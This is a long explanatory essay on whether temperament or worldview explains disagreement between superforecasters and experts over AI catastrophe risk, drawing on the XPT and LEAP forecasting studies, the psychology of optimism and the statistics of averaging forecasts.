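Months of argument changed few estimates, which could mean that the two sides differ in temperament as well as in what they believe. No published study appears to have tested this directly by giving people who forecast AI risk an optimism questionnaire and comparing their scores with their estimates. The indirect evidence is consistent with temperament playing some part, probably a small one.

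### How psychologists measure optimism

Psychologists usually measure dispositional optimism with the Life Orientation Test, which Michael Scheier and Charles Carver introduced in 1985 and revised in 1994. In the revised test, people rate their agreement with ten statements on a five-point scale. Three are hopeful, such as "Overall, I expect more good things to happen to me than bad" (*The Role of Optimism and Psychosocial Factors in Athletes Recovery*). Three are gloomy, such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will" (*Neurostructural correlates of optimism*). The other four, such as "It's easy for me to relax", are fillers that make the test's purpose less obvious. Researchers reverse the scores for the gloomy items and add up the six answers, which usually gives a total from 0 to 24.

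Optimism scores stay fairly stable for years. Four groups of students retook the test after 4, 12, 24 and 28 months, and their two scores correlated at 0.68, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.79, according to *Loneliness and Optimism among Polish Nursing Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 would mean that the first score did not help predict the second.) Because these correlations are below 1, someone who is unusually optimistic today will probably be a little closer to average next year.

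Psychologists disagree about whether optimism and pessimism are opposite ends of one scale. Scheier and Carver meant their optimism test to measure a single trait, but *Can Optimism, Pessimism, Hope, Treatment Credibility and Treatment Expectancy Be Distinguished* reports that a model with two separate traits fitted the Dutch version best. If there are two traits, a person could expect few good things and few bad ones, and would be hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist.

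A bigger problem for the AI debate is that most of the items are about the person's own life, and none are about humanity. People can expect a happy marriage and a long career while thinking that civilization is in serious danger.

Dispositional optimism also differs from unrealistic optimism, which is a mistake about one's own future. The psychologist Neil Weinstein showed in 1980 that students, on average, thought they were more likely than their classmates to have good things happen to them and less likely to have bad ones, which couldn't be true of all of them. The Life Orientation Test records what people expect without comparing it with what happens, so it can't distinguish people who make this mistake from people whose high expectations are correct.

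Still, there is some evidence that optimism affects the probabilities people have in mind. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* used a laboratory task to estimate how likely each participant assumed a reward was before seeing much evidence. This starting belief correlated with optimism scores at 0.44 and did not correlate significantly with any other personality trait measured. Participants as a whole were slightly pessimistic, so the more optimistic ones were not necessarily too hopeful.

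In this kind of model, a starting belief works like imaginary past experience of α rewards and β failures, which gives a starting estimate of α/(α + β). After k rewards in n real trials, the estimate becomes

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

Suppose an optimist starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and a pessimist with the reverse. Their first estimates are 60% and 40%. After 90 trials with 45 rewards, their estimates are 51% and 49%, so the evidence has almost erased the difference. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no trials to learn from, so if temperament influences any forecasts, it should influence theirs, although predicting rewards in a laboratory is very different from predicting the fate of humanity.

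### Do pessimists judge more accurately?

A theory called depressive realism once seemed to be a reason to trust gloomy people. In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose whether to press a button, watch whether a green light came on, and then rate their control over the light from 0 to 100. In some versions, pressing made no difference to how often the light came on, so the right answer was zero. Students who weren't depressed tended to claim some control if the light came on often or won them money, while mildly depressed students gave more accurate ratings.

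Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the button task in a preregistered 2022 study of 246 online workers and 134 students. They found no link between depressive symptoms and either illusions of control or overconfidence. In 2012, Michael Moore and David Fresco reviewed 75 studies of depressive realism and found an average effect of only 0.07 standard deviations. Even a large effect would have been weak evidence about AI forecasts, because depression differs from dispositional pessimism and forecasting differs from judging your control over a light.

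Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later worked on the XPT, made a more relevant comparison in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He scored almost 30,000 predictions from almost 300 experts, including "boomsters", who expected human ingenuity to keep making life better, and "doomsters", who expected growth to run into disastrous limits. Accuracy barely differed between boomsters and doomsters, or between experts on the political left and right.

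How the experts thought did matter. Tetlock called some of them hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and others foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. In *Expert Political judgment*, a review of the book, Collins describes this as the one dimension that separated accurate experts from inaccurate ones. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination.

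Boomsters and doomsters can both be hedgehogs, and Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that those who are share the same flaw. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he adds that hedgehogs do especially badly on longer-term predictions. Knowing more makes them worse, because they use their knowledge selectively to justify increasingly extreme forecasts.

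Tetlock sorted boomsters and doomsters by what they believed about the world, so his result is not about dispositional optimism either. But it suggests that we can infer little about forecasters' accuracy from whether they are hopeful or gloomy about AI. Each side in the 2023 study could also accuse the other of being hedgehogs, since the concerned group relied heavily on the idea that a more intelligent species displaces others, and the skeptics on the idea that the world changes slowly. LeCompte notes in *Expert Political Judgment* that hedgehogs tended to predict too much change, which counts slightly in the skeptics' favour. However, a habit of expecting little change would be a serious fault if AI does cause a sharp break with the past.

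### Personality and the public's view of AI

Several surveys link personality to views of AI. They cover the public, not forecasters, and they mostly ask about attitudes instead of probabilities.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US adults in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", took a ten-item personality test, and answered questionnaires on loneliness, self-esteem and social skills. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most disagreed with the statements about doom. People who were lonelier or more neurotic, meaning prone to worry and low mood, viewed AI's large-scale effects less favourably, while those who were more agreeable, more sociable or more familiar with technology viewed them more favourably.

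Of these results, the one on neuroticism comes closest to showing an effect of gloomy temperament. However, the test had only two items for each of five traits, and how much someone worries about a disaster can differ from how likely they think it is. Some people, for example, worry a great deal about plane crashes but consider them very unlikely.

In *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025), Christian Montag and colleagues propose a tendency they call "AI pessimism aversion", an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. They surveyed 543 people from several countries. Those who felt in control of their own lives tended to be more positive about AI, and pessimism aversion statistically accounted for part of this link. To the researchers' surprise, dislike of risk was more or less unrelated to pessimism aversion. The new measure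 overlapped strongly with single questions about whether people had positive or negative attitudes to AI, so it may mostly measure attitude. A questionnaire also cannot establish that someone is overly optimistic about AI when the size of the danger is disputed.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) measured how strong such links are. The study asked 1,100 people, chosen to represent the German population, to each rate 15 of 71 things AI might do in the next decade. People who were more open to new experiences thought these developments were more likely (a correlation of 0.136), and older people saw more risk in them (0.197). Squaring these correlations shows that openness accounts for about 2% of the variation in perceived likelihood, and age for about 4% of the variation in perceived risk. These effects are small, and they concern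 developments such as criminals misusing AI more than they concern human extinction.

Some findings also conflict. Guingrich and Graziano linked agreeableness to favourable views of AI, but Brauner and colleagues cite a Turkish study that linked it to unfavourable ones. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, extraverted women were less likely than introverted ones to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, whereas earlier research had found introverts more positive about AI. Results that change direction between samples provide little basis for predicting what a particular forecaster will say.

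Matthew Billet and colleagues studied beliefs about the end of the world among 1,409 religiously diverse Americans. About a third expected it in their own lifetime, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*. The researchers measured how near people thought the end was, whether they thought humans, divine forces or both would cause it, how much personal control they felt, and whether they expected the end to be good or bad. They also asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. People who thought the end was near and humans would cause it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention.

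Expecting doom isn't the same as pessimism, because a person can expect the end to be good. Someone who believes that the world will end soon and that paradise will follow could score as an optimist on the Life Orientation Test and still give a very high probability of doom.

### Do people who fear AI fear everything else?

In the XPT, forecasters who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for unrelated dangers. Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), discusses a question that asked participants for the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The third of participants most concerned about AI put the chance at 0.14%, and the least concerned third put it at 0.01%.

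Clancy infers that either experts are too pessimistic or superforecasters are too optimistic, and thinks the first is more likely. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes may choose to study them, and may not get feedback that corrects them. Clancy sees no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would do well in forecasting tournaments, and says tournaments would expose anyone who was too optimistic in general. For this and two other reasons, Clancy thinks there is about a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right.

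One problem with this argument is that it treats groups sorted by belief as if they were sorted by expertise, although the most concerned third could include superforecasters and the least concerned third could include experts. Tournaments might also favour people who underestimate the risk of catastrophe, because most questions cover a year or two in which no catastrophe happens, and forecasters do well by expecting little change. The Brier score, which tournaments usually use, does little to discourage such underestimates.

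It is also unclear whether 0.14% is too high. Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, though the true interval could be several times shorter or longer. That gives roughly a 0.46% chance of one between 2022 and 2100. On volcanoes alone, the worried participants were right if three in ten such eruptions would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and the other group was right if only one in 46 would. Because the two groups' estimates differ, at least one group was wrong about natural disasters, but the difference doesn't show which one.

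The correlation between different fears could also arise because participants applied the same assumption to every danger, rather than from temperament. Anyone who thinks that modern societies would collapse after two failed harvests should give high estimates for supervolcanoes, nuclear war and several other threats. Evidence about food supplies could change that belief.

Differences in how forecasters use small probabilities are another possible cause. One forecaster may treat 0.1% as the smallest number worth writing down, while another is comfortable with 0.0001%. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 XPT forecasters gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did the same for extinction from nuclear war. Nobody can know that these events are impossible, so the zeros probably come from rounding or from a feeling that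 such tiny numbers aren't worth distinguishing. A habit like this would affect a person's answers about every danger, making them correlate even if the person were neither hopeful nor gloomy.

The pandemic forecasts, which Clancy takes from the XPT report, help narrow down the cause of the disagreement. The table shows median probabilities for 2100 at the end of the tournament. The experts here specialized in biological risks.

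| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills more than 10% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 10% | 0.85% | 4% | 4.7 |
| Extinction from natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The two groups almost agreed about the risk of a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and before the tournament both had put it at 1%, so the experts were not gloomier about everything. But the groups' estimates of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of a hundred. The difference grew as history became less useful as a guide. The reward experiment would lead us to expect this if the groups differed in temperament, because starting beliefs matter most when evidence is scarce. But we would also expect it if they differed in how far they trust theory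 where there is no historical record.

### Conscientiousness and openness

The 2023 researchers didn't measure personality, but they suspected differences in traits other than optimism. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute says the skeptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated a lot by email, which suggests they may have been more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience.

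The skeptics' behaviour has explanations other than conscientiousness. Most skeptics were superforecasters, who were used to answering long lists of questions by a deadline, and the skeptics had more to read. Also, conscientiousness might make a forecast more careful, but there is no particular reason it should make the forecast lower.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results predicted that experts willing to do something as strange as join a months-long tournament about the end of the world were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and that this might be the main reason they accepted arguments for AI risk. The reader also expected the participants most worried about AI to be more neurotic, because neuroticism resembles a general assumption that the world is dangerous. That could explain why the most and least worried participants largely agreed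 on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed so much about extinction.

This is a reasonable guess, and giving the participants personality tests would have checked it. The German survey by Brauner and colleagues gives it only limited support. More open people were more likely to expect AI developments to happen, but the survey did not find that they saw more risk in those developments.

Even if temperament does affect estimates, groups sorted by belief would be a poor substitute for groups sorted by temperament. Suppose optimism has a correlation of −0.2 with estimates of AI risk, which would be at the upper end of what the German survey found for any trait. Take two groups whose average estimates are three standard deviations apart, roughly as they might be if researchers recruited from both extremes. The expected difference in optimism is then

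0.2 × 3 = 0.6 standard deviations

If we picked one person at random from each group, the more worried one would also be the more optimistic about a third of the time.

### Worldview and trust in long arguments

The rival explanation is that the two sides differ in how they think the world works and in how much they trust arguments with many steps. The 2023 researchers found signs of both, and the difference in trust could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose AI extinction requires five steps, and a forecaster gives each the same probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. An AI expert who gives each step 50% arrives at about 3%, while a superforecaster who gives each step 33% arrives at about 0.4%. These results are close to the XPT medians, so a modest disagreement at each step is enough to produce an eightfold gap. The gap between 25% and 0.1% in the 2023 study would need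 a larger disagreement, of about 76% against 25% at each step.

This arithmetic also makes temperament and worldview hard to separate. A hopeful person might lower the probability of each step a little, and a gloomy person might raise it. If one says 60% and the other 70% at all five steps, their final estimates are 8% and 17%. Each could sincerely explain the difference as a disagreement about AI without noticing that temperament contributed to it.

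In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests who appeared on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the premises where opposing arguments split. About 40% of these basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about what will happen, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

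Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun gives three separate arguments that the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy relies on one long argument that permanent control is impossible.

That contrast fits the idea that worried people rely more on long arguments, but the average difference was small. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions averaged 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47. If every premise were 90% likely and all were necessary, the extra length would lower the conclusion's probability only from about 56% to 54%. Length therefore explains very little compared with how much people trust each premise, which counting premises doesn't measure.

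Koçak and colleagues also say that they studied people's public statements, which may not reflect the reasoning that led them to their opinions. A forecaster whose temperament made AI seem frightening would still defend that view with claims about causes and predictions, because podcast hosts ask for these. So the results show what the two sides argue about, but can't rule out temperament as the reason each side finds its own premises plausible.

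Differences in knowledge or training could matter too. In Field's survey, the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But people who are already worried have more reason to study safety, so the worry may have come first. Lack of knowledge also doesn't explain why the skeptics in the 2023 study hardly changed their views. One reader of that study's summary suggested that people familiar with academic philosophy become wary of long arguments because they have seen many plausible ones fail to convince other philosophers. If so, professional experience might explain some of what looks like personality.

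### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test directly and cheaply whether temperament or worldview drives the disagreement. They could give forecasters the Life Orientation Test before any discussion of AI, then ask them to estimate the risks from AI and from natural disasters with a known frequency, and to rate how much they trust long theoretical arguments on unrelated subjects. If temperament drives the disagreement, optimism scores should predict estimates for all the dangers, especially those with little historical evidence. If worldview drives it, trust in those arguments should predict the AI estimates better than optimism does.

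The main difficulty would be finding enough forecasters. If optimism affected AI estimates as strongly as it affected beliefs in the reward experiment, a study would need about 40 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the correlation were only 0.2, it would need about 190, more than the 169 who took part in the XPT.

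## Which camp has forecast AI better, and have the two moved closer since?

Experts have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters, but both groups greatly underestimated it. Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact by more than experts have, and the two groups now agree about most aspects of progress. It is harder to tell whether their estimates of catastrophic risk have moved closer. The groups differ in expertise, and nobody has measured whether they also differ in dispositional optimism.

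### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Four of the AI questions were about performance on well-known tests. Three were the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to the results AI went on to achieve, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported them.

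| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The evidence favours the experts by somewhere between about 2.8 to 1 and 65 to 1. The higher figure comes from multiplying the ratios for the four results, which assumes that the results are independent. But the same improvements in language models probably drove all four. The lower figure is the typical ratio for one result, and it applies if we treat all four as a single event.

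The experts also did badly. They gave none of the four results even a 50% chance, and they gave Olympiad gold less than 10%. Because both groups erred in the same direction, averaging their forecasts would not have cancelled the errors. The average would have been more accurate than the superforecasters' forecasts but less accurate than the experts'.

An earlier exercise had a similar outcome. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, with superforecasters on the platform Hypermind doing so by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters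 still guessed too low. This is some evidence that knowing the field helps people learn from their mistakes, though both exercises included the MATH test, so their results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

### Too little AI, too much green technology

The experts' lead on AI looks less like special insight given their forecasts on climate technology, where they overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

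Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. People who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it. If so, AI experts were closer partly because their field happened to move fast. Steinhardt's results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, since enthusiasm alone wouldn't make people better calibrated from one year to the next.

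Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology such as green hydrogen, so their errors also don't seem to come from general optimism or pessimism. Either disposition should have pushed both sets of forecasts in the same direction. Temperament could still have affected individual forecasters, but a single correction for hopefulness would have made one set of forecasts worse.

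### Why a good record doesn't pick a side on extinction

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile among XPT participants.

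The participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

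The institute hoped that short-range accuracy would help show whose long-range estimates to trust. It divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared their median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With at most 169 people, a correlation would have needed to be about 0.15 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak link. It probably would have detected a strong one, unless 38 questions are too few to measure accuracy well.

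The no-change rule did well, which is another reason to doubt that these questions could identify the right people. Anyone who expects little change in the short run scores well on them, whatever happens later.

The experts have done better on the AI questions alone, but that doesn't show that their 3% for AI extinction deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Extinction depends on much besides test scores, including whether developers can control their systems, how governments respond and how well people recover from disasters. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that skill at predicting AI capabilities does not carry over to politics, the economy or culture. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions held up, but most of its political and cultural ones didn't. One essay is a small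 sample, but the argument applies to both camps, since both must guess how institutions will react.

Underestimating the speed of AI should still make a forecaster reconsider the danger. Suppose someone agrees with the median LEAP expert that AI catastrophe by 2100 has a 2% chance if progress to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore anything in between. If this person gives rapid progress a 10% chance, their overall estimate is

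0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

If the surprises of recent years lead them to triple the chance of rapid progress, it becomes

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

That large change of mind about speed multiplies the estimate of catastrophe by only about 1.6, while the XPT experts' estimate of AI catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters'.

The next XPT answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer would again favour one group on how fast AI advances, without settling what AGI would do.

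### More surprises since 2025

LEAP has asked a new panel about AI since the summer of 2025, and AI has repeatedly advanced faster than the typical forecast here too. The clearest example is in mathematics. In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

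In November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. This one event can't refute a 10% forecast, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the median expert's forecast was barely above the historical rate for mathematicians working without AI. They had solved one problem in 25 years, which implies roughly an 8% chance of another in any two-year period.

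Some experts did much better. A tenth of them gave a probability of about 45% or more for 2027, which earns a logarithmic score of −0.8 or better now that the event has happened. A quarter gave 3% or less, which earns −3.5 or worse. Experts therefore differed from one another far more than experts and superforecasters differed as groups, and dividing people by expertise would have done little to find the forecasters who were right.

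Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. They also pointed to AI's Olympiad results and to the fact that computers can check mathematics. Those who gave low probabilities thought the problems needed a kind of creativity that language models lacked, and several expected that only a new type of AI could supply it. One mathematician reasonably distinguished Olympiad problems, which gifted students solve in an afternoon, from problems that can take up a whole career, but the forecast still turned out wrong.

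Many of the low forecasters also noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. Anyone who thought the question required an awarded prize could have given a very low figure for 2027 while still expecting AI to find a proof, so some of the apparent error may come from the waiting period.

Experts also underestimated AI's progress on a programming benchmark. In late 2025 LEAP asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the model had solved 5 of 15 problems, while earlier models had solved three between them.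 The jump was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, but the score still matched the 2030 forecast years early.

By the spring of 2026 forecasters had raised their forecasts of AI progress, but AI nearly reached their new year-end predictions within weeks. LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, included a question about METR's measure of the longest software tasks AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long a human expert would need. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

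Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve even at their own work, forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in early 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat them on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, and experts expected it by 2030. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that by July the institute thought AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters. That would still fall short of beating them, but it would leave little of the gap those forecasts assumed.

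### Superforecasters move towards the experts

Superforecasters no longer consistently expect less from AI than experts do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), found that the two groups mostly agreed in LEAP's first three waves and that experts tended to expect more progress where they differed. In one exception from those waves, the median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the median expert expected 25%.

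The eighth wave had more exceptions. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks, at the same 80% success rate, by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. These differences are small, but in 2022 superforecasters had expected AI to reach milestones much later than experts did.

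The best evidence of movement comes from a question LEAP asked twice. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, participants predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The figures below come from people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

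| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but "technology of the century" by 2026. Experts had also come to favour "technology of the century" more strongly by then.

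Experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts in those nine months, although nobody had organised a debate. Superforecasters may have moved partly because they saw the experts' forecasts in LEAP's early results, published in November 2025. But if the groups had only been copying each other, experts should have lowered their forecasts. Something outside the panel probably moved both groups, and rapid AI progress is the obvious candidate. The public's forecasts hardly changed over the same period, perhaps because most people follow AI less closely.

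The evidence that superforecasters moved more than experts is weaker than the evidence that they moved at all. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, which suggests that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9. If about 50 of the 264 participants were superforecasters, the 0.19 difference between the two groups' movements would have a standard error of about 0.14, so chance could fairly easily produce it. The superforecasters' own rise of 0.39 is about three standard errors from zero, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

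A higher level on this scale also doesn't mean more danger, because a technology can be both very important and good. In the same wave, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. The groups have converged on AI's importance, but the disagreement that XPT participants struggled to settle was about its danger.

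### Agreement about harm, and the missing half of the catastrophe figures

The Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about harm in LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026. It defined a major harm event as one caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that the event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to arise from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

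Superforecasters thus had the most favourable view of AI's overall effect and were also the most confident that it would do serious harm. Someone can hold both views, just as they can expect cars to be very useful and also to cause accidents, but the combination makes it hard to call superforecasters simply optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk don't necessarily mean they thought AI was harmless. The threshold for a catastrophe is over 800 million deaths, more than ten million times the threshold for a major harm event, so a forecaster can expect a major harm event and still doubt that a catastrophe will happen.

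The institute's summary of the wave gives median forecasts of catastrophe itself for experts but not for superforecasters. The experts' figures can still be compared with those from 2022, which Hadshar reported in a summary of the XPT's AI forecasts written with the institute. The LEAP columns show experts' forecasts under slow and rapid progress to 2030.

| AI catastrophe by | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | XPT experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026, slow | LEAP experts, 2026, rapid |
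|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, LEAP experts imagining slow progress gave almost the same answers as the XPT's superforecasters, and LEAP experts imagining rapid progress gave almost the same answers as the XPT's experts. This could mean that the XPT's dispute was about speed, with superforecasters expecting slow progress and experts expecting rapid progress. Their forecasts about Bostrom and the Olympiad fit this explanation. But the match may be partly a coincidence, because the concerned and skeptic groups of 2023 both expected AI to surpass people at most work by 2100 and still disagreed enormously about extinction.

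Combining the LEAP experts' estimates into one figure requires some guesswork. In 2025, the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, leaving 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall estimate is about 4% to 8% by 2100. This is only a rough guide because it mixes averages with medians from different surveys. The range is below the 12% that XPT experts gave in 2022, so at first glance experts appear to have moved towards superforecasters.

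### Different experts, not changed minds

The lower figure does not show that any expert changed their mind, because the two panels contained different kinds of people. Many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism. LEAP's organisers looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult. Murphy and colleagues invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, employees of leading AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. They added people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI and some whom other participants recommended. An economist who studies automation might have put the chance of catastrophe at a few percent in both 2022 and 2026.

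LEAP also has a self-selection problem. Of the 4,013 people on its lists for the four kinds of expert, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. The organisers reweighted the answers to make the participants resemble the people on the original lists, and their main conclusions didn't change. But reweighting can correct only for recorded characteristics, such as someone's field, and not for how worried people were before they decided whether to reply, unless worry is correlated with those characteristics.

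The conditions also differed. XPT participants gave their final forecasts after months of reading and argument, while in LEAP's first three waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on a whole survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. XPT participants gave one probability of AI catastrophe by each date, while LEAP participants gave separate probabilities under different scenarios, which may change how people think about the risk.

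To test whether experts and superforecasters are converging on the likelihood of catastrophe, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question twice, as they did about AI's importance. LEAP's organisers plan to repeat questions from earlier waves, starting in the panel's second year.

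## When do opposite biases cancel in an average?

People who mix optimists and pessimists hope that one group's errors will offset the other's, even if nobody changes their mind. That hope is partly justified, because the squared error of an average is never higher than the average squared error of the estimates in it. But the average will be close to the truth only if the errors on each side are about the same size and the two sides share few errors, and nobody can tell from the estimates alone whether either condition holds.

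### What averaging removes

A person's estimate of a risk has four parts:

estimate = truth + shared bias + personal bias + noise

Shared bias is an error that everyone on the panel makes, perhaps because they all read the same misleading report. Personal bias is one person's steady tendency to estimate higher or lower than other people. Noise is the part of an estimate that would change if the same person answered again next week, for instance because a different argument came to mind first.

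If one person's noise is unrelated to another's, the noise in the average shrinks as the panel grows, and the average of a hundred people has about a tenth of the noise of one person. Personal biases shrink in the average only if the panel has people on both sides, so adding more optimists to a panel of optimists leaves the average as optimistic as before. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that everyone on the panel shares.

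Take the optimist who says 1% and the pessimist who says 9% when the true risk is 4%. Ignore noise, and suppose their personal biases are equal and opposite. Their estimates, in percentage points, are then

4 + 1 − 4 = 1 and 4 + 1 + 4 = 9

The shared bias is one point, and the average of 5% is wrong by exactly that much. If the true risk is 12%, the same two estimates break down as

12 − 7 − 4 = 1 and 12 − 7 + 4 = 9

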